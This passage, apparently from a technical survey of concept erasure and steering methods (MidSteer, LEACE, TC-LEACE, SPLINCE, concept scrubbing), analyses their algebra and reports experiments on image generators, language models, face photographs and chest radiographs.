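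The reasoning is close to that for LEACE. In whitened coordinates, the constraint determines how the matrix acts on one direction, and the smallest edit leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. If no input has the target label, $c_t$ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. If the target is everything outside the source class, $c_t = -c_s$ and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch. The theorem also covers several pairs of concepts at once.

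### Where the source mean lands

Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the prevalences of the two concepts and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ their means. As for any class label, $c_s = p_s(\mu_s - \mu)$ and $c_t = p_t(\mu_t - \mu)$. Substituting $\mu_s$ into the formula gives

$$m(\mu_s) = \mu + \frac{p_t}{p_s}\,(\mu_t - \mu).$$

The source mean lands on the target mean only if the two concepts are equally common. If motorcycles are half as common as horses, the horse mean ends up halfway between the overall mean and the motorcycle mean. If motorcycles are ten times as common, the horse mean's offset from the overall mean is ten times too long. LEACE-Switch overshoots for the same reason. Dividing each covariance by its concept's prevalence would fix this.

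In their experiments, Gaintseva and colleagues estimate $c_s$ and $c_t$ from 1,000 examples for each pair of concepts, but they do not say how many come from each concept. If the numbers are equal, which seems the natural choice, the ratio is 1 and the source mean reaches the target mean. A developer who estimated the covariances from ordinary text, where harmless passages far outnumber toxic ones, would get a very different edit.

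If the overall mean came from horse and motorcycle prompts alone, the two labels would be complements and MidSteer would reduce to LEACE-Switch. The two methods behave very differently in the experiments, so the mean presumably comes from a broader set of prompts.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimate $\Sigma$ separately, from 50,000 general prompts unrelated to either concept. The closed form satisfies the constraint for any invertible $\Sigma$, so the choice of $\Sigma$ affects only which edit counts as smallest. Using general prompts to measure the size of an edit is reasonable when the aim is to leave general behaviour unchanged. These prompts need no labels, so collecting enough of them is easier than collecting enough labelled data for the within-class covariances in MiMiC. On Llama 2 7B, the results hardly changed once the sample exceeded about 5,000 prompts.

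### A linear estimate in place of the label

With equal prevalences, the formula simplifies to

$$m(x) = x + g(x)\,(\mu_t - \mu_s), \qquad g(x) = \frac{(\mu_s - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{(\mu_s - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_s - \mu)}.$$

The conditional translation of Singh and colleagues adds the same vector, $\mu_t - \mu_s$, but multiplies it by the label, which is 1 for source inputs and 0 for all others. MidSteer replaces the label with $g(x)$, a linear score that equals 1 at the source mean and 0 at the overall mean. Source inputs therefore move by different amounts, and other inputs also move if their score is not zero.

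Whether the target class stays in place depends on its own score. If $\kappa$ is the value of $g$ at the target mean, the difference between the two means after the edit is

$$m(\mu_s) - m(\mu_t) = \kappa\,(\mu_s - \mu_t).$$

When $\kappa$ is 0, the source mean moves to the target mean, which stays fixed, so MidSteer is a case of mean matching between the two classes. When $\kappa$ is $-1$, the two means swap. The constraint allows either outcome. If a linear function can identify the source class perfectly, $\kappa$ is $-p_s/(1-p_s)$, which is about $-0.05$ when the source class makes up 5% of the data and $-1$ when it makes up half. MidSteer therefore works best as a one-way edit when the source concept is rare.

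Suppose the data are standardised, the source and target are equally common, and their means are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ respectively. MidSteer sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$, which puts both means at $(0, 2)$. A reflection along the difference between the two means swaps the coordinates, which sends the target mean to $(2, 0)$.

Replacing the label with an estimate makes the edit larger. MidSteer's mean squared change equals that of conditional steering with true labels divided by $(1-p_s)R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the source label's variance that the best linear predictor explains. If the source class makes up 5% of the data ($p_s = 0.05$) and $R^2$ is 0.8, MidSteer's mean squared change is about a third larger.

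In return, the model needs no label or classifier while it runs. Gaintseva and colleagues edit the output of attention blocks, which end in a linear layer $Wh + a$. Replacing $W$ with $AW$ and $a$ with $Aa + b$ builds the edit into the weights. Conditional steering can't be built into the weights this way because it is not a single affine map. Preparation is also quick. Estimating $\Sigma$ took less than half an hour for Qwen2.5 14B, a language model, and each new set of 1,000 concept prompts takes about a minute on one H100 processor.

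### Horses into motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with plain steering and LEACE-Switch, but not with conditional steering or with adding the mean difference to every input. In the main image test, they changed horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL by editing the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. They used 80 prompt templates, such as "a photo of a [concept]", with ten random seeds each.

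The CLIP score in the table measures how well an image matches a word. The last two columns give the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the edited images differ from the unedited ones.

| Method | Strength | Horse prompts: motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: FID | Cow prompts: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
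| Plain steering | 2 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Plain steering and LEACE-Switch also turned motorcycles into horses, as expected of a reflection, while MidSteer left the motorcycle score unchanged. This is the clearest result in the paper and follows from the algebra if $\kappa$ is close to zero.

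LEACE-Switch needs a strength of 2 to cover the distance that MidSteer covers at 1, so comparing the two at equal strength gives MidSteer the larger edit. On cows, their results are nearly identical, and they remain so at higher strengths if LEACE-Switch runs at twice MidSteer's strength. With LEACE-Switch at 5 and MidSteer at 2.5, the FID for cows was 166.2 and 162.3, and many of the cows had apparently become motorcycles too. MidSteer's advantage over LEACE-Switch here is therefore that it protects the target concept. Both methods protect other concepts by using the covariance matrix.

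The language models responded differently. In the Llama 2 7B experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each text concerned a concept on a scale from 0 to 10. At strength 1, where MidSteer meets its constraint, the horse score of texts about horses fell only from 9.8 to 9.7. It fell to 1.2 at strength 2 and to 0.1 at strength 3, where the same texts had a motorcycle score of 9.5. At that strength, texts about motorcycles kept a motorcycle score of 9.8 under MidSteer, compared with 4.4 under plain steering and 3.4 under LEACE-Switch.

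Gaintseva and colleagues do not explain why strength 1 has so little effect on text. One possible reason is that they edit only the attention outputs, while the rest of the model's state still carries the word "horse" from the prompt. The edits that work on language models are stronger than the one the theorem describes. With equal prevalences, strength $\beta$ moves the source mean past the target mean by $\beta - 1$ times the original distance between them.

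Large strengths also damaged related concepts. When MidSteer changed chihuahuas into muffins at strength 5, the dog score of texts about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7. At strength 3, the switch had already mostly succeeded and the dog score was still 9.5.

### Toxicity into helpfulness

For a safety-related test, Gaintseva and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B from toxicity towards helpfulness. The model continued prompts that were themselves toxic, and a classifier scored the results. Without steering, the average toxicity was 0.371:

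| Strength | Plain steering | LEACE-Switch | MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 |

MidSteer's main result is a reduction in toxicity to 0.281 at strength 5. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, although helpfulness was the target. Plain steering at the same strength did not reduce toxicity and badly damaged the model. Its helpfulness fell to 0.029, and its average score on four unrelated concepts fell from 8.46 to 3.11.

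MidSteer's lead over LEACE-Switch is less certain. The image results suggest that MidSteer at strength 2 is comparable to LEACE-Switch at strength 4, and at those strengths their toxicities are nearly the same (0.343 and 0.339). MidSteer's lower scores come from larger edits than any Gaintseva and colleagues tried with LEACE-Switch. Its toxicity also rose between strengths 3 and 4 before falling again, and without error bars it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

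On Qwen2.5 14B, where toxicity started at 0.265, no method had a clear lead. At best, MidSteer lowered toxicity to 0.245, LEACE-Switch to 0.244 and plain steering to 0.239, but plain steering's best score came with a large loss of helpfulness. At strength 3, plain steering reached 0.253 with helpfulness intact.

A similar test changed violence into peace in SDXL's images, but its results are hard to interpret because the main text and appendix report different figures. In the main text, MidSteer lowers the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, compared with 28.2 for LEACE-Switch. In the appendix, both methods lower it from 61.1 to 52.8. The appendix still supports the claim about the target concept. At strength 5, MidSteer raised the peace score of images meant to show peace from 54.9 to 65.0, while the other two methods lowered it to about 48.

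### The comparison on erasure

For erasure, MidSteer and LEACE are the same map, so the appendix in effect compares LEACE with plain projection. At strength 2, both lowered the horse score of SDXL's horse images from 71.0 to about 48. Plain projection disturbed the cow images much more than LEACE did, with an FID of 79.8 against 33.1. But it disturbed images of legislators slightly less, with an FID of 30.3 against 34.1, so using the covariance matrix does not reduce the disturbance to every unrelated concept.

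On language models, LEACE again did better than plain projection, but not at the strength the theory recommends. At strength 1, where the mean difference should vanish at every edited layer, the horse score on Llama 2 7B fell only from 8.6 to 8.5. At strength 3, LEACE gave a horse score of 0.6 on Qwen2.5 7B and kept the five other concepts at 8.3 or above, while plain projection left a horse score of 3.6 and reduced the others to between 3.9 and 5.1. On Llama 2, LEACE at this strength removed horses almost completely, but the other concepts fell to between 3.3 and 4.6. By the formula, a strength of 3 leaves a mean difference of $-2\delta$. The edit that stopped these models from writing about horses therefore reversed the original difference and doubled its size, so a linear classifier could still have detected the concept.

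## Equal means overall, unequal means within task labels: face photographs and chest radiographs

The edits so far compare two classes across a whole dataset. A recipient of the edited data often knows each input's label for some other task, and the classes can still differ among inputs that share that label. He et al. study a hospital that wants to share image embeddings, the representations an image model computes, so that others can train classifiers to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, because that would disclose past treatment. But doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone lets an attacker make a good guess.

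### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

Let $y$ be the task label, equal to 1 for a collapsed lung, and let $z$ be 1 if there is a chest tube. Write $\pi_z$ for the share of group $z$ that has a collapsed lung. The association between task and attribute is

$$\beta_{\text{assoc}} = \pi_1 - \pi_0.$$

In the radiographs that He and colleagues use, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one, so the association is about 0.77.

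An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can try to detect tubes by ranking every patient with a collapsed lung above every patient without one. This ranking has an AUROC of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta_{\text{assoc}}$, or 0.886 here. He and colleagues call this kind of inference "imputation". The hospital can't prevent it if recipients are meant to learn the diagnosis.

If the embedding carries no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attack can exceed this ceiling, so an AUROC above 0.886 shows that it carries more. A lower AUROC doesn't rule this out, because the attacker may use the diagnosis poorly and still be able to spot tubes among patients who share it. He and colleagues therefore also measure the AUROC among images with the same diagnosis and average it over the two diagnoses. The diagnosis alone gives 0.5 on this conditional AUROC.

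The corresponding condition for linear predictors is task-conditional guardedness, which requires linear guardedness to hold separately among inputs with the same task label. By the equivalence theorem, the attribute groups must then have equal means within each label, whereas LEACE makes their means equal only overall.

### Why the two conditions conflict

Suppose task-conditional guardedness holds. Every input with task label 0 then comes from a group with mean $m_0$, and every input with label 1 from a group with mean $m_1$, whatever its attribute. Since a share $\pi_z$ of attribute group $z$ has task label 1,

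$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = (1-\pi_z)\,m_0 + \pi_z\,m_1 = m_0 + \pi_z\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Subtracting the mean of one attribute group from that of the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z=0] = \beta_{\text{assoc}}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so both conditions can hold only if the task and the attribute are unassociated or if $m_1 = m_0$. If $m_1 = m_0$, no linear predictor can beat a constant on the task, so a hospital could not train a useful linear classifier for it on these embeddings.

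Suppose 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung, so the association is 0.6. If a feature averages 0 for healthy lungs and 2 for collapsed ones, its mean is 1.6 in the tube group and 0.4 in the other, a gap of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. An edit can close this gap by lowering the feature by 1.2 for everyone with a tube. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube then average 1.2 lower than those without.

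The conflict remains even when erasure is perfect. If the edited representation is statistically independent of the attribute, the same argument applies to the average of any function of any score, linear or not. Any score that carries information about an associated task must then also reveal something about the attribute among examples with the same task label. He et al. relate this to a known conflict in fair classification between treating groups equally overall and treating them equally among people with the same true label. The TPR gap in the biographies concerns the second kind of equality, since it compares men and women within an occupation.

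When $y$ and $z$ are not associated, the two conditions are compatible, but neither implies the other. For example, let $y$ and $z$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the representation be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The representation is independent of $z$, but anyone who knows both the representation and $y$ can determine $z$ exactly.

### The cost of erasing an associated attribute

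A two-coordinate example shows what LEACE does under a strong association. The first coordinate depends only on the tube and the second only on the diagnosis, so each of the four combinations of $y$ and $z$ has the mean $(z,\, 2y)$. Within each combination, the coordinates are normally distributed and uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Half the patients have a tube, and the association is 0.6 as before.

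The mean difference between patients with and without a tube is $\delta = (1,\, 1.2)$. Its second entry exists only because of the association. LEACE has to remove this direction, and apart from scaling, $x_2 - 1.2\,x_1$ is all that remains. Its averages are:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | 0 | −1.2 |
| Collapsed lung | 2 | 0.8 |

Both columns have an overall mean of 0.4, as guardedness requires. However, patients with a collapsed lung and a tube now score only 0.8 above healthy patients without a tube. Such pairs make up 64% of all pairs of one patient with a collapsed lung and one healthy patient. Erasure lowers the AUROC of the best linear score for the diagnosis from 0.93 to 0.71. It barely hinders an attacker who knows the diagnosis, since the AUROC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis falls only from 0.76 to 0.71.

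He and colleagues turn this into a formula for predicting the cost. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average scores of the two task labels within an attribute group, in standard deviations. If the scores are normal with equal spread and $\Delta$ is the same in both attribute groups, the AUROC after erasure is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta_{\text{assoc}})\,\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta_{\text{assoc}})\,\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

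When the association is positive, the left-hand value applies to pairs in which the collapsed lung has a tube and the healthy lung does not, and the right-hand value applies to the reverse. The pairs that gain are always rarer than the pairs that lose. A hospital can estimate $\Delta$ from the unedited embeddings to predict this part of the performance loss before erasing anything.

### What an associated task adds to a steering vector

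He and colleagues study erasure, but the same calculation applies to steering. Let $\mu_{yz}$ be the mean of inputs with task label $y$ and attribute $z$. The mean difference between the attribute groups splits exactly into

$$\delta = \big[\pi_1(\mu_{11} - \mu_{10}) + (1-\pi_1)(\mu_{01} - \mu_{00})\big] + \beta_{\text{assoc}}\,(\mu_{10} - \mu_{00}).$$

The bracketed term averages the differences that the attribute makes within each task label. The last term multiplies the association by the task's own mean difference among inputs without the attribute. Mean-difference steering moves inputs along both terms.

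In the two-coordinate case, the bracket is $(1, 0)$ and the last term is $(0,\, 1.2)$, so the task contributes 59% of the vector's squared length. Suppose a frozen layer diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever $x_2$ exceeds 1. Before steering, it misses 16% of collapsed lungs in images with a tube. Subtracting $\delta$ to make these images resemble those without a tube raises the miss rate to 58%.

The loss of accuracy on the tweets fits this account. In the most biased subset, the association between dialect and sentiment was 0.9. If sentiment shifts the representation equally in both dialects, matching the mean representations of the two dialects leaves only $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, of the average difference between positive and negative tweets.

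*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes an even stronger association. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it nearly always answered that it follows. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations in failed cases from those in successful ones. Success was almost completely tied to which answer the model gave, so the vector mostly encoded the answer. When they applied it only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy reached 100%. On the other questions, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model found contradictions that weren't there. A direction found by PCA lowered accuracy to 44.2%, so the problem lay more in the data than in the use of averages.

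A developer who has both labels can use the bracket alone as the steering vector, or balance the fitting data so that the association is zero. Either choice leaves the overall means of the original data unequal, for the same reason as in erasure. Both choices also require examples of every combination of labels, which are scarce when the association is close to 1. Xenos and colleagues caution that unnoticed imbalances can remain even in a deliberately balanced dataset.

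### TC-LEACE and SPLINCE

He and colleagues' own eraser, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the attribute means within each task label. Let $c_w$ be the covariance between representation and attribute among inputs with $y = w$, and let $P_C$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_0$ and $\Sigma^{-1/2}c_1$. The map is

$$r_{\text{TC}}(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P_C\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

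This is the LEACE formula applied to a label with two entries. The entry for task label $w$ is $z$ minus its average among inputs with that label, and zero for all other inputs. The covariance of $x$ with this entry is the probability of label $w$ times $c_w$, so removing it sets $c_w$ to zero. TC-LEACE therefore makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that meets the conditional constraint. It removes up to two directions, while LEACE removes one. Fitting the map requires $z$ and the task label, but applying it requires only $x$.

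In the two-coordinate case, $c_0$ and $c_1$ both point along $(1, 0)$. TC-LEACE keeps $x_2$ and replaces $x_1$ with its best linear estimate from $x_2$. The AUROC for the diagnosis is 0.92, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis learns nothing more about the tube. The overall means still differ by 1.2 in $x_2$, so TC-LEACE does not provide overall guardedness.

SPLINCE keeps it. This is the projection by Holstege and colleagues that an earlier version of their paper called SPLICE. It sets the covariance with the attribute to zero and preserves the covariance with the task label exactly. For two binary labels, let $c_y$ be the covariance between representation and task label. The map is

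$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}, \qquad g = \delta - c_y\,\frac{c_y^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{c_y^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_y}.$$

LEACE has the same form with $g = \delta$. LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ that depends on a linear estimate of the attribute. SPLINCE adjusts this estimate to have zero covariance with the task, so the subtraction does not change the task covariance. If $\delta$ and $c_y$ are parallel, $g$ is zero and no such map exists.

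In the two-coordinate case, LEACE shrinks the average difference between the diagnoses in $x_2$ from 2 to 0.68. SPLINCE keeps it at 2, which helps a frozen layer fitted to a difference of that size. But SPLINCE does this by stretching the one remaining coordinate, which also raises the standard deviation within each combination of labels from 1 to about 2.4. Both erasers map the same direction to zero, and a linear model retrained without a penalty on large weights performs identically on either output. SPLINCE also has to leave differences between the concept groups' means within each diagnosis, because it keeps both overall guardedness and the linear task signal.

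### Chest tubes in radiographs

The hospital experiment uses CANDID-PTX, which contains 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a collapsed lung, 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both. He and colleagues computed embeddings with two medical models, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP, and with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

They split the data by patient. One part served to fit the eraser and to train classifiers for the diagnosis, another to train the attackers, and a third to test both. The attackers were logistic regressions and small neural networks, with or without the true diagnosis as an extra input, and the reported attack uses whichever type did better on validation data. With RAD-DINO, the AUROCs were:

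| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting tubes within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attack without the diagnosis stayed below the ceiling of 0.886. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. Within diagnoses, LEACE and TC-LEACE leak about equally. TC-LEACE looks worse in the attack without the diagnosis because it is designed to keep the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway.

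LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from pairs in which only one of the two images showed a tube. For these pairs, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from the unedited embeddings, but the observed loss was 0.128. The formula overestimated the loss because LEACE equalised the means only approximately on new patients. When He and colleagues used the within-group AUROCs measured after erasure and corrected for the remaining mean difference, the error fell to 0.002. As in the two-coordinate case, collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without.

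TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the lost AUROC on all three models. Part of the recovery could come from the classifier using the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But on images without a tube, the classifier's AUROC was also higher after TC-LEACE (0.854) than after LEACE (0.808), so the shortcut does not explain all of the recovery.

The gain on new patients is in accuracy, not privacy. In the earlier test of estimation error, fitting TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE, on the released images brought a logistic regression down to about chance. With LEACE fitted the same way, a logistic regression given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. This leakage is expected from the conflict, and it is small. On new patients, TC-LEACE leaked slightly less than LEACE among images with a collapsed lung (0.594 against 0.604), but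 more among those without one, where few examples show a tube. Overall, estimation error outweighed the benefit of the better target.

Even when the erasers were fitted on the released images, the neural networks could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

An older defence made the attribute easier to detect. It subtracts the part of each embedding that a regression on the true attribute predicts, which is the oracle erasure EleutherAI warned about. The neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 on unedited RAD-DINO embeddings to 0.944, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP's. One reason is the split of $\delta$. In the two-coordinate case, subtracting $(1,\, 1.2)$ from images with a tube replaces a within-diagnosis difference of 1 in $x_1$ with one of 1.2 in $x_2$, so tubes become easier to detect.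 Mean-difference steering with true labels has the same effect, because its output differs from oracle erasure's only by a constant vector.

These results come from a single pair of labels, and He and colleagues had explored the same images before fixing their analysis plan. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

### Pairs of attributes in face photographs

To see how the effects depend on the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face photographs of 10,177 people, labelled with 40 attributes. They treated one attribute as the task and another as sensitive, for example smiling and high cheekbones, and chose 100 such pairs before the main experiment. Of these, 85 had enough images, and their associations ranged from 0 to 0.684 in absolute value. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

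After LEACE, attackers given the task label still detected the sensitive attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. By this measure, LEACE left more than 90% of the original leakage. Nearly all of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. On CLIP embeddings, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579, rising to 0.619 in the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

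The formula predicted the loss accurately for linear classifiers. Using only the unedited embeddings, it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in their cross-group loss, the part that comes from comparing images with different values of the sensitive attribute. A regression on the strength of the association alone explained 41% to 53%. The formula greatly overestimated the loss for neural networks, which lost almost nothing.

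For most pairs, LEACE left little cross-group loss to recover, with an average between 0.011 and 0.014. Among the most strongly associated pairs, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE lowered it by about two thirds. Among the most weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. A custodian therefore gains from TC-LEACE mainly when the association is strong, and can check its strength from the labels before choosing an eraser.

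## What nonlinear classifiers and later layers do after means are matched

In the tests on faces and radiographs, neural networks could still detect the hidden attribute after a linear eraser equalised the means. The layers after an edit in a model are nonlinear too, so they may still detect the attribute and undo the edit.

### A label that survives equal means

Suppose that every input of class 0 has the representation 0, and that an input of class 1 has the representation $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Both class means are 0, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. On balanced data, no threshold on $x$ is right more than 75% of the time. The absolute value of $x$, however, is always 0 in class 0 and always 1 in class 1. A neural network can compute it with two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

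$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad |x| = h_1 + h_2.$$

After LEACE, representations of face photographs still held most of the concept information in this form. He and colleagues tested four image models and averaged the results for each over 85 pairs of attributes. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as *LEACE* guarantees. On photographs of new people, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 without knowing the task label.

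A nonlinear model can also restore an association that it wasn't trained to find. In the radiographs, He and colleagues tested how well a classifier's score for a collapsed lung ranked patients with a chest tube above those without. After LEACE, the AUROC of this ranking fell from 0.909 to 0.569 for a linear classifier, but it was 0.880 for a neural network trained on the erased data. Most of this association is unavoidable in an accurate classifier, since the true diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886.

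*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also tests its edits with a small neural network. It reports better task performance at the same linear leakage, but does not claim to remove the concept completely.

### Leakage through a softmax classifier

Some earlier work assumed that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that while the layer's scores are linear in the representation, its softmax probabilities and predicted category are not.

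Their example has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the clusters are at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the first and third belong to class 1 and the others to class 0, both class means are $(0,0)$. A classifier with four output categories, whose weight vectors are the cluster positions multiplied by 3, gives the correct cluster a probability of 99.5%. A second linear classifier that receives the predicted category can then identify the class perfectly by answering "class 1" for the first and third categories.

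The softmax makes the class means differ again. The first output's probability averages about 0.50 in class 1 and 0.002 in class 0, although its score before the softmax averages zero in both classes.

Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any data that straight boundaries divide into $K$ regions, each containing only one class. For such data, some classifier with $K$ categories makes predictions that reveal the class almost completely.

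They also prove that a downstream classifier with only two categories cannot leak a guarded two-valued concept, because thresholding a score and then thresholding the result is no more powerful than thresholding once. But the proof uses a different form of guardedness, which considers predictors that output only two possible probabilities, and equal means do not guarantee it. In the earlier example with class 1 at $+1$ and $-9$, a classifier that checks whether $x$ exceeds 0.5 outputs "yes" for 90% of class 1 and none of class 0, so its output leaks the class.

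To test the multiclass result, Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. They then trained two linear classifiers together to recover it, feeding the output of the first into the second. Four to eight intermediate categories were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. Such a pair is in effect a small neural network trained to find gender, so the result shows what a determined attacker could do, but not that an ordinary occupation classifier leaks as much. In a separate test with pairs of occupations, classifiers trained to predict the occupation leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

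### How a later layer can rebuild the difference

The ReLU units in the first example could also belong to the next layer of an edited model. Their outputs $(h_1, h_2)$ have a mean of $(0,0)$ in class 0 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ in class 1, even though their inputs have the same mean in both classes.

Applying LEACE again at this layer removes the new difference. If the classes are equally common, every input of class 0 moves to $(0.25, 0.25)$ and the inputs of class 1 move to $(0.75, -0.25)$ or $(-0.25, 0.75)$, so both means are $(0.25, 0.25)$. But if another ReLU follows, it replaces the negative entries with zero, which raises the mean of class 1 to $(0.375, 0.375)$. The means differ again, though by less than before, and a layer with suitable weights could enlarge the gap.

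This complicates experiments that erase a concept at one layer to find out whether a model relies on it. *LEACE* reports such a test on BERT, which predicts missing words. Erasing part of speech at a single layer had only a mild effect on BERT's predictions up to layer 8, and the largest effect came at layer 11 of 12. The paper concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated there. But BERT may also need the information earlier and be able to reconstruct it in the layers that follow an early edit, whereas few layers remain after an edit at layer 11.

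### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, the procedure that *LEACE* proposes for this problem, erases the concept at every layer. It would be simplest to fit all the erasers on the unedited model and switch them on together. But each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the mean difference at a later layer may no longer point in the direction that its eraser removes. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in order:

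1. Compute the first layer's input for a labelled set of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the edited activations to obtain the input to the next layer.
4. Fit LEACE to that input, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Each eraser is thus fitted to the activations it will receive when all the erasers are in use. Storing the activations of the entire text between steps took up to 500 GB in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

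The main test removed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. A tagging program labelled the words, and the experiment used about 4 million tokens for fitting and another 4 million for evaluation. The measure is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. As a control, the experiment also removed a random subspace of the same dimension at each layer. The last column shows a baseline that predicts every token from its overall frequency alone.

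| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

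Random erasure did almost no harm, while removing part of speech made every model much worse. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. It attributes the gap between LEACE and SAL to collateral damage to other useful information. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. SAL as tested here has no constant term, so it also removes the average the classes share along the erased directions, which probably adds to the harm.

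The LEACE figures probably include collateral damage too. On three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed model did worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context altogether. Losing part of speech alone should not do that, so the edits must have disrupted something else. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a few random directions out of thousands account for little of the variation in the activations, while the directions for part of speech may account for a lot. The LLaMA results are easier to interpret because those models' loss stayed well below the baseline's, but even there the increase is best read as an upper estimate of how much the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech.

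### Where the shared mean lands

An edit's effect on a frozen model depends partly on where it puts the shared mean. That location also determines whether erasing toxicity could make the model write more toxic text, as Singh and colleagues worry.

The two-dimensional example shows when this happens. Let class 1 be toxic text, let both classes follow normal distributions, and suppose that a later layer with fixed weights produces toxic output whenever $x_1$ is positive. The table gives the share of inputs that lead to toxic output, for two mixtures of inputs:

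| Edit | Half of inputs toxic | 5% of inputs toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19% |
| LEACE, fitted on data that are half toxic | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE, fitted on data that are 5% toxic | 4% | 4% |
| Steering the toxic class, with true labels | 16% | 16% |

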